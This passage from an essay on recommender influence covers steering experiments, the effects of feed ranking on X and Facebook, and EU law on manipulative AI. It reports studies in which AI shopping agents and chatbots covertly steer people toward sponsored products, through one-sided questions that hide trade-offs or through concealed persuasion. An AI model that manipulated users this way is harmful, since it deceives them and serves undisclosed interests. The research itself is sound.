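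A deeper limit is that CoShop can measure the benefit of informing people but can't be used to check whether an agent is steering them. It fixes the right item before the conversation starts, and nothing the agent does can change it. Every preference the shopper forms is therefore correct, and forming more of them can only help. The simulated shopper can't be talked into wanting the wrong item. An agent that pushed a different item would get a lower score, but so would one that was bad at searching, and there is no way to distinguish the two from the benchmark's results.

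### Steering with the same tools

Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, shows that an agent can steer a user by choosing which question to ask. In one of his simulated cases, a shopper is choosing between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. Pair B is more comfortable, but pair A is much better on another feature. The agent asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more. A shopper who cares mostly about that other feature, but slightly more about comfort than battery life, truthfully answers "comfort". A separate recommender, which has no information about B's sponsorship, then picks B for her. On Li's scale, B scores 0.525 for her, while A would have scored 0.760.

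Across 40 such cases, one-sided questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. They made 12 shoppers worse off and none better off. An agent that had the sponsorship information but was instructed to stay helpful made no difference. The study shows that true answers to fair-sounding questions can lead someone to the wrong product. It doesn't show that any company does this, because the harmful agent was following explicit instructions and there were no real shoppers.

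Real people are easy to steer too, at least when the choice is small. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and had 2,012 people choose a book to keep. Of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 26.8% of those using a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first. When the chatbot had instructions to persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, and few people could tell which books it had been promoting. When it also had instructions to hide what it was doing, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and even fewer people noticed the promotion.

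The researchers then offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. If people had arrived with firm preferences, steering them towards a random fifth of the catalogue should have left them with books they valued less. One explanation is that many had no firm preference and the conversation gave them one. In that case, the "right item" that CoShop depends on may not have existed. But the dollar test is a crude measure, since most people in every group took the money. About 5% of those the chatbot had tried to persuade switched from the book to the dollar after learning which books were sponsored.

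An honest explanation of boot width and a sales pitch for the wrong boots may both work by making one feature prominent. They differ in whether the agent also mentions the features that count against its suggestion, which an auditor could check in the transcripts. Li had an AI judge review 20 of the one-sided conversations. The judge found that all 20 recommendations were consistent with the shopper's answers, but that in every case the question had left out a relevant trade-off.

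### Users who hold back

CoPref treats every change in the shopper as progress. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) instead assumes that users want to keep the opinions they came with, and that they deliberately click less when they notice their opinions changing.

An opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Let *x₀* be the user's original opinion, *xₖ* his opinion at step *k*, and *u* the position of the recommended item. Leaving out the influence of friends for the moment, his next opinion is

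*αx₀ + βxₖ + (1 − α − β)u* if he clicks, and

*(αx₀ + βxₖ) / (α + β)* if he doesn't.

The weight *α* pulls him back towards where he started, and *β* keeps him where he is. After *K* steps, his satisfaction is

*λ × (average enjoyment per step) − (1 − λ) × |x_K − x₀|*

where *λ* is the importance he gives to enjoyment as opposed to keeping his opinion. A passive user always clicks with the same probability. A reactive user divides that probability by a fixed number greater than 1 each time he finds himself at least *δ* away from his original opinion.

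Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would carry the reactive user beyond *δ*, his clicking probability eventually falls to zero. As an invented example, suppose *α* is 0.4, *β* is 0.1 and he starts at 0. The platform always recommends items at 1, and each click gives him 1 unit of enjoyment. If he clicks every time, his opinion settles at about 0.56, and his satisfaction is *λ* − 0.56(1 − *λ*). If he stops clicking, his opinion and satisfaction both return to 0. He is better off stopping whenever *λ* is below about 0.36, and the platform then gets nothing from him.

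Suppose the recommender instead shows him weaker items, at 0.35. His opinion settles at about 0.19 even if he clicks every time. With a tolerance *δ* of 0.2, he never needs to cut back. He is always better off than he was with the stronger content, and if *λ* is above about 0.16, he is also better off than if he had stopped clicking. The limit on influence has made the recommender more useful to him, and also more profitable, because the platform keeps all his clicks.

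Mollabagher and Naghizadeh leave the study of platforms that respond to drift to future work, but one of their simulations suggests the same thing. When the platform tried new content every few steps and kept whatever got the most clicks, the reactive user reached the limit of his tolerance less often, because the platform could find content closer to his opinion.

Restraint has this benefit only under certain conditions. The user has to notice that he is changing, care about the change, and be able to skip items or leave. Most people in the e-book experiment did not notice that a chatbot was trying to influence them. The platform also has to value the clicks he would make months from now. Bob, the convert to conspiracy videos, would not protect himself if he judged each new video by his present opinions and forgot his original ones. A user's friends may also keep clicking and pass the influence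 along. In a simulation with 10,000 users, people who held back ended up close to where they would have been if nobody had clicked, but social influence had still moved them.

The model also treats every departure from *x₀* as a loss. It would rate the listener who came to love jazz as less satisfied, even if she was glad of the change. The model therefore describes people who want protection from a particular kind of change, such as a drift in their politics, much better than people who want something new.

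### Shopping, entertainment and news

In shopping, a recommender seems to help mostly by teaching the shopper about options and features. Her deeper tastes don't have to change, and what she learns about boots only has to last until she buys a pair. A penalty on changing only tastes, not beliefs, would therefore probably do a shop little harm. But it would also do little to prevent steering, which worked in Li's simulation without changing the shopper's tastes.

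For entertainment, the answer is more mixed. The MovieLens and Netflix results suggest that most of a recommender's day-to-day help comes from telling people about films they are already disposed to like. But a lasting change of taste can be the most valuable thing a service does for someone. The listeners in the small study by Nonnemaker and colleagues came to like a new genre, which matching to their old tastes would not have achieved. A penalty on changes of taste would therefore do little harm to most listeners on an ordinary evening but a great deal of harm to a few of them over several years.

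News is the hardest case because its purpose is to inform people, which means changing what they believe. A limit on belief change would make a news feed nearly useless, while the 48-hour test by Kasangu and colleagues suggests that a limit on changes in what readers like might barely reduce its usefulness. But a feed that is allowed to change beliefs can also change opinions, as happened with Bob.

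A shopper finds out on her first long walk whether the advice about shoe width was good, but a newspaper reader seldom gets such a test. Whether a report is accurate and whether it leaves out something important are credence features, which most readers can't judge without further knowledge that they would often have to get from the same feed.

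## Third disputed question: what have limits cost and changed on real platforms?

A reader who can't check whether his news feed is accurate will also struggle to notice how it has affected his opinions. Researchers can measure this effect by giving similar people different feeds and comparing the people afterwards, as they have done on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and X (called Twitter until July 2023). These experiments either removed engagement-based ranking or moved particular kinds of posts. None trained a recommender with an influence penalty, but their results give some idea of the downsides of restraining a recommender. European law is another source of evidence, because it already restrains recommenders that millions of people use.

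### Turning the ranking off

A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts someone follows, newest first. *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) describes a Facebook test of a nearly chronological feed that kept some other rules, such as those that ensure variety. Engagement fell by about 20%, and people saw about 15% less political content. Time on the site was still falling when the analysis appeared, so the eventual loss may have been larger.

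During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), this lowered engagement and substantially changed the political content people saw, but had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes. These results alone do not show that ranking has little political influence or that a penalty would have little to prevent.

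Gauthier and colleagues' own experiment gives a reason to doubt that. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American users of X to either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people finished. Before the experiment, 76% used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the assignment turned the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

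Turning the algorithm on increased engagement and moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction. For example, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off did not move views back. Neither switch detectably changed which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

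The asymmetry probably arose because people kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. It showed them more posts from conservative activists, and some people followed those activists. By the end, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. The 60% figure comes from a few hundred participants, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

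This weakens the case for using a chronological feed as a neutral baseline. If an earlier recommender led someone to follow partisan accounts, a penalty measured from their chronological feed would treat those accounts' influence as part of the person's natural development. It also suggests that a restraint does more good before people are exposed than afterwards.

The comparison between turning the algorithm on and turning it off isn't entirely random, because people had chosen their original feeds. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other measured differences, but people who pick a chronological feed may differ in unmeasured ways, such as how much they want to control what they see. The shift in opinion seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

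### A ceiling on the loss of engagement

Under some assumptions, these experiments also limit how much engagement an influence penalty could cost. Suppose the penalty measures each user's shift *D* from the course she would have followed on a chronological feed, and that *D* can't be negative. The recommender always has the option of showing her the chronological feed, which involves no shift and so no penalty. Whatever policy it chooses instead must score at least as well:

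*E(chosen) − λD(chosen) ≥ E(chronological)*

Since *λD* is zero or more, it follows that

*E(chosen) ≥ E(chronological)*

So no penalty weight can reduce engagement by more than switching to the chronological feed would. The same is true of a strict limit that uses this baseline, because the chronological feed always satisfies it. Taken at face value, the Facebook test implies a maximum loss of around a fifth of engagement.

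The argument holds only if the recommender predicts its effects correctly and finds the best policy. Both sides must also cover the same period, and the Facebook test may have ended too soon. The argument doesn't cover the 2022 penalty from Carroll and colleagues, in which the shift could be negative. Most importantly, the ceiling depends on the baseline. If the baseline is no recommender, the worst case is a system that recommends nothing, as in Bob's examples.

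A company would not find a fifth reassuring. But the ceiling shows that a strict limit doesn't have to make a social network useless if the designer measures influence relative to a feed that people already use.

### Moving hostile posts

Other researchers kept the platform's ranking but changed the position of certain posts. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) recruited X users in the summer of 2024 to install a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them, and about a tenth of the posts in the average feed met that threshold.

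The extension pushed hostile posts further down the feed in one experiment and added hostile posts higher up in a separate one. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that the team didn't remove anything. The altered feeds lasted a week, and the 1,256 people who completed the study rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Compared with people whose feeds stayed the same, those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift in feeling with three years or more of the long-term rise in American hostility between the parties.

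The researchers found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reshares, and they think any effect on engagement would be small. Their figures make that less certain. People who had hostile posts moved down in their feeds liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and reshared 0.46%, compared with 0.74%. Chance could explain these drops of about 16% and 38% in a sample of this size, but a company would want to know whether it did.

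A longer experiment had enough people to detect much smaller effects. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people for up to six months around the 2024 election. They tested five rankings against the platforms' own:

- One moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults and outrage.
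- A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- A fourth replaced them with political posts that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value.
- The last added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

On average across all five, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Use fell slightly on Facebook and Reddit and rose slightly on X.

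| Change to the feed | People, including controls | Change in use | Change in attitudes |
|---|---:|---|---|
| X's algorithm on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,206 | Up 0.14 standard deviations | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| X's algorithm off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 3,759 | Down 0.06 standard deviations, not significant | None detected |
| Hostile posts lower on X (Piccardi and colleagues) | 727 | None significant | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
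| Five other rankings (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | Per day: 22 seconds less on Facebook, 12 less on Reddit, 19 more on X | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

The effects on hostility and use are both small. The extension worked only on computers, so participants still saw the usual feed on their phones. Stray and colleagues expect that hostility would fall further if the platform itself changed the ranking, partly because people who write posts would adapt to it. The drop in use could grow for the same reasons.

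The five rankings are also an unusual kind of restraint, since their designers wanted to influence people. A penalty measured from the platform's usual feed would count the extra warmth between the parties as a shift and discourage it. The experiment therefore supports choosing which kinds of influence to allow much more than it supports limiting the amount. It doesn't settle who should choose. Participants had agreed to take part without knowing which ranking they would get, but a platform that applied such a ranking to all its users would be nudging their politics without their consent.

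Companies sometimes make such changes on their own. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, says that the system's predictions of who would reply had been the largest source of posts that provoke anger. The company then gave friends' posts a fifteenfold boost in those predictions, and Bier credits this change with cutting posts that provoke anger by an order of magnitude. He gives no figures for the effect on engagement.

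### A slanted copy of YouTube

If feeds can warm or cool people's feelings by two degrees, a feed that mostly agrees with viewers might also harden their opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage, and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total.

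In three of the experiments, people watched up to five videos and chose each new one from four recommendations. The slanted version of the site recommended three videos that took the same side as the one just watched, while the balanced version recommended two. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, which grew more and more extreme for some of them.

The slant changed what people watched. On average, the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose was 6 percentage points higher on the slanted site than on the balanced one, and among those conservatives chose it was 12 points lower. Opinions hardly changed. The clearest exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and made moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 more conservative.

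Among moderates, the slant significantly changed viewing time in two cases. In one experiment, those who started with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer on the slanted site. In another, those who started with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less. These differences are large, since the average session lasted about 23 minutes. A rule requiring balance would have greatly reduced viewing in the first group and greatly increased it in the second.

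Liu and colleagues point out that they can't rule out effects from months of viewing or on a small, vulnerable group. Opinions on gun control are also unusually fixed. But the result counts against the idea that a one-sided feed quickly radicalises most people. It also gives no support to the simulated user-tampering effect, in which posts from the opposing side made people more partisan, because the balanced site showed people more opposing videos and they did not become more extreme.

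### Losses that users recognise

A fall in engagement is a loss to the company. To find out whether users also lose something, researchers have to ask them.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2022 influence penalty, surveyed 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They then asked each user about every tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

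People rated tweets from the engagement-based ranking only 0.06 standard deviations higher than tweets from the chronological feed, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 lower. Those political tweets were much angrier, and the ranking's tweets left readers feeling worse about the other party. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site. Judging by these results, removing it would considerably reduce use of the site but take away little that users wanted. In the X experiment, people who switched to the algorithm likewise used X more without reporting any improvement in their well-being.

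Ranking by people's stated wishes can make a feed more one-sided. Milli and colleagues re-sorted each user's set of about twenty tweets by how much the user wanted them and kept the top ten. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own party but barely changed hostility towards the other party. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided. Twenty tweets is a very small pool, though, and a platform with more posts to choose from could probably find civil ones from the other party that people would be happy to read.

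By contrast, the prosocial rankings barely changed total use, but people reported slightly more negative experiences on the platforms. A company tracking only minutes of use on X would have missed this loss. Stray and colleagues found no effect on users' well-being.

Some losses are harder to see. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, used a similar extension to hide toxic posts and comments instead of moving them. They followed 664 people on Facebook, X and Reddit over six weeks. Filtering raised symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by about 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of harmless posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts doesn't by itself explain the result.

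The clearest change was in loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary acquaintances, and almost absent for those who mainly used Reddit, which is organised around topics. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that even an angry post from a friend tells people something about that friend, and that the filter cut people off from what those around them were discussing. They recommend labelling toxic posts and letting people decide whether to open them, or filtering posts from celebrities and organisations more heavily than posts from friends.

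The people who had posts removed from their feeds were no more likely than others to report a change in their experience of social media. They were worse off but apparently didn't connect this with the feed, so a satisfaction survey that asked only about the feed might have missed the harm. The study is small, and it seems to conflict with Piccardi and colleagues' finding that people felt less angry and sad while scrolling when hostile posts were moved down. Both findings may hold, since people who keep scrolling can still see posts that were moved down, and feeling calmer while scrolling doesn't necessarily mean better health after six weeks.

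### The European ban on manipulative AI

The experimenters chose restraints they could program into a browser, whereas legislators have to write rules for systems they have never seen. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain manipulative AI systems. The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

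The ban has several elements, and a system breaks it only if all of them are present. They look rather different for the feed that hardens a political viewer's opinions to get more clicks than for the boot website that accurately explains why soles matter.

| Element | Political feed | Boot website |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Disputed: he sees every post, and nobody planned the sequence | No |
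| Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Arguable: his clicks on one side nearly double, but his judgement may be intact | No: she is better informed |
| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Yes, if a click is a decision | Yes |
| This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to | Hard to show | No |

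The element about impaired decision-making does most of the work of separating the two. The Act doesn't count a change of behaviour as distortion merely because it is large. The shopper may abandon the boots she was about to buy, but she does so because she knows more. Someone whose feed hid the fact that a boot leaks would be less able to decide well, even if he ended up buying the pair he had always planned to buy. (In that case, the ban still wouldn't apply, because his decision would not have changed.)

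Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a difficult social or economic situation. It requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique.

### Where the Commission puts persuasion

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the ban. They are meant to help companies and national authorities apply the law consistently, but they are not binding, as DLA Piper (2025) notes, so courts can interpret the Act differently.

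The Commission protects ordinary influence mainly through a category it calls lawful persuasion. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, an AI system breaks the ban only if it distorts behaviour in a way that goes beyond lawful persuasion. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) describes such persuasion as transparent and respectful of individual autonomy.

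Transparency is hard to define for a feed. X had published source code for its ranking a few months before Gauthier and colleagues began their experiment, which found that the algorithmic feed showed posts from news organisations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Someone could have had access to all that code without realising that his feed now showed fewer posts from reporters and more from campaigners. A requirement that persuasion be transparent is easy to meet if publishing code is enough, but hardly any platform meets it if each user has to understand what the ranking does to his own feed.

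The legal scholar Théo Antunes draws the line more narrowly, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies boundary between influence and manipulation under AI Act*. He distinguishes five ways in which AI systems influence people and regards only persuasion as positive. In persuasion, he writes, "the AI system seeks to convince through logical reasoning". That describes a chatbot that argues about tax policy, but a row of film posters presents no argument. A recommender could therefore fall outside this idea of persuasion without doing anything most people would call manipulation.

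### The charge that the harm threshold is too high

Critics can argue that the requirement of significant harm allows most manipulation. Privacy World's lawyers write that the guidelines could be read as permitting manipulation that isn't intended to be harmful, for instance "to be able to offer a better service", a purpose almost any company could claim.

The Act doesn't support Privacy World's stronger reading of the guidelines, that a company must intend to cause harm. It covers systems with the objective *or the effect* of distorting behaviour, and it requires only that significant harm happen or be reasonably likely. The recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, state that a company need not have intended the harm. Intention does matter in judging the techniques, because manipulative techniques have to be purposeful. It is hard to say how that word applies to a recommender that learned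 a manipulative sequence by trial and error, since its engineers may never have known about the sequence.

Even without a requirement of intent, the ban's threshold of significant harm excludes a lot. The chatbot that secretly promoted sponsored e-books in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues clearly meets most of the ban's other conditions, but the worst result was a less suitable free book. The chatbot that covertly argued about economic policy would probably fall outside the ban too, because such a small shift in opinion is hard to call significant harm.

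Significant harm is even harder to identify in feeds. X's algorithm made people's opinions more conservative by about an eighth of a standard deviation, but that isn't a harm, and few people would want a regulator to decide that it was. Of all the results in these experiments, the rise in anxiety and depression looks most like significant harm, and it came from a filter designed to protect people.

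Defenders have reasonable answers. The Act's recitals include harm that builds up over time, which would matter if a feed wore someone down over several years. The harm can also fall on other people or on a group, so many small effects might add up. A ban with such large fines should be reserved for serious cases, because milder laws cover the rest. European consumer law, for example, already requires a shop to disclose paid placement in its search results, whether or not anyone suffers significant harm.

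These answers show that the ban has some use. It would clearly apply to a companion app that used false claims to isolate a depressed user from his family. But much of the criticism still holds for recommenders. The influence that worried the people who proposed influence penalties is gradual, unplanned and spread over millions of people, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove almost every element of a violation.

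### The charge that the wording is too broad

The opposite worry is that a law covering unintended effects could apply to every recommender that works, because an effective recommendation leads someone to make a decision they would not otherwise have made. The film recommendations on MovieLens did this, and a company can hardly avoid promising its investors that its own recommendations will too.

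The text of the Act gives this charge little support. Changing a decision is only one element of the prohibition, and an accurate recommendation that suits someone's tastes neither impairs their ability to decide nor harms anyone. The recitals add that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A music service that introduced a listener to jazz would not violate the prohibition even if it changed her tastes completely. The influence penalties described so far are all less permissive.

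The worry applies more to how companies react to the law than to how courts would apply it. Words such as "appreciably" and "significant" are vague, so a cautious legal department might remove a feature that no judge would have banned. Companies that serve teenagers or people in debt have more reason to be cautious, because their users may count as vulnerable. Showing that this happens often would require evidence of withdrawn features, which none of the published field experiments looked for.

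So the harm threshold makes the ban weak against political feeds, but it also limits the burden on everyone else. If legislators lowered the threshold, they would have to rely much more on the idea of lawful persuasion to protect ordinary personalisation, and that idea isn't yet clear enough for that.

### A feed without profiling

Another European law, the Digital Services Act, gives users a choice of recommender and avoids defining manipulation in this case. Article 38 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things like someone's interests or behaviour. The Act also requires platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and, where they offer several versions, to let people switch between them easily.

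A feed without profiling could show everyone in a country the same popular videos instead of showing posts in chronological order. Such a feed can still influence people, and ranking by popularity may favour the same provocative posts as a profiled feed does. But it can't learn that a particular viewer becomes more profitable after a week of posts that make him angry.

Most users lose nothing from the option, since nobody has to choose it. How much the others lose depends on the service. The Netflix estimates described earlier suggest that recommending whatever is most popular would reduce engagement by 12%. On a social network, users partly personalise their feeds by choosing which accounts to follow, so a feed of those accounts' posts can remain quite useful.

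An optional chronological feed is limited as a restraint because people have to look for it. On X, where the algorithmic feed was the default, about a quarter of the participants in the 2023 experiment had been using the chronological one. They were somewhat older and better educated than the other participants and used X more for news. The people who might benefit most from a different feed may be the least likely to look for one.

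Platforms can also make it tiresome to choose a feed without profiling. In a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ruled in October 2025 that Meta had to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose such a feed and keep it. The apps had been returning people to the personalised feed. Meta said it would appeal.

The Digital Services Act also has a broader requirement that the largest platforms assess and reduce the risks their design creates. In 2024 the Commission opened investigations of TikTok and Meta that covered possible "rabbit hole" effects, and in February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its personalised recommender, broke the law. In 2025 it consulted the public on a Digital Fairness Act, which could add rules on addictive design and unfair personalisation. These measures don't require proof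 that a particular person made a worse decision, so they suit gradual effects better than the AI Act's ban does.

Letting users easily choose their feed, and keeping that choice in place, would probably help new users most. People who have used a ranked feed for years can turn it off, but they will still see posts from the accounts it led them to follow.
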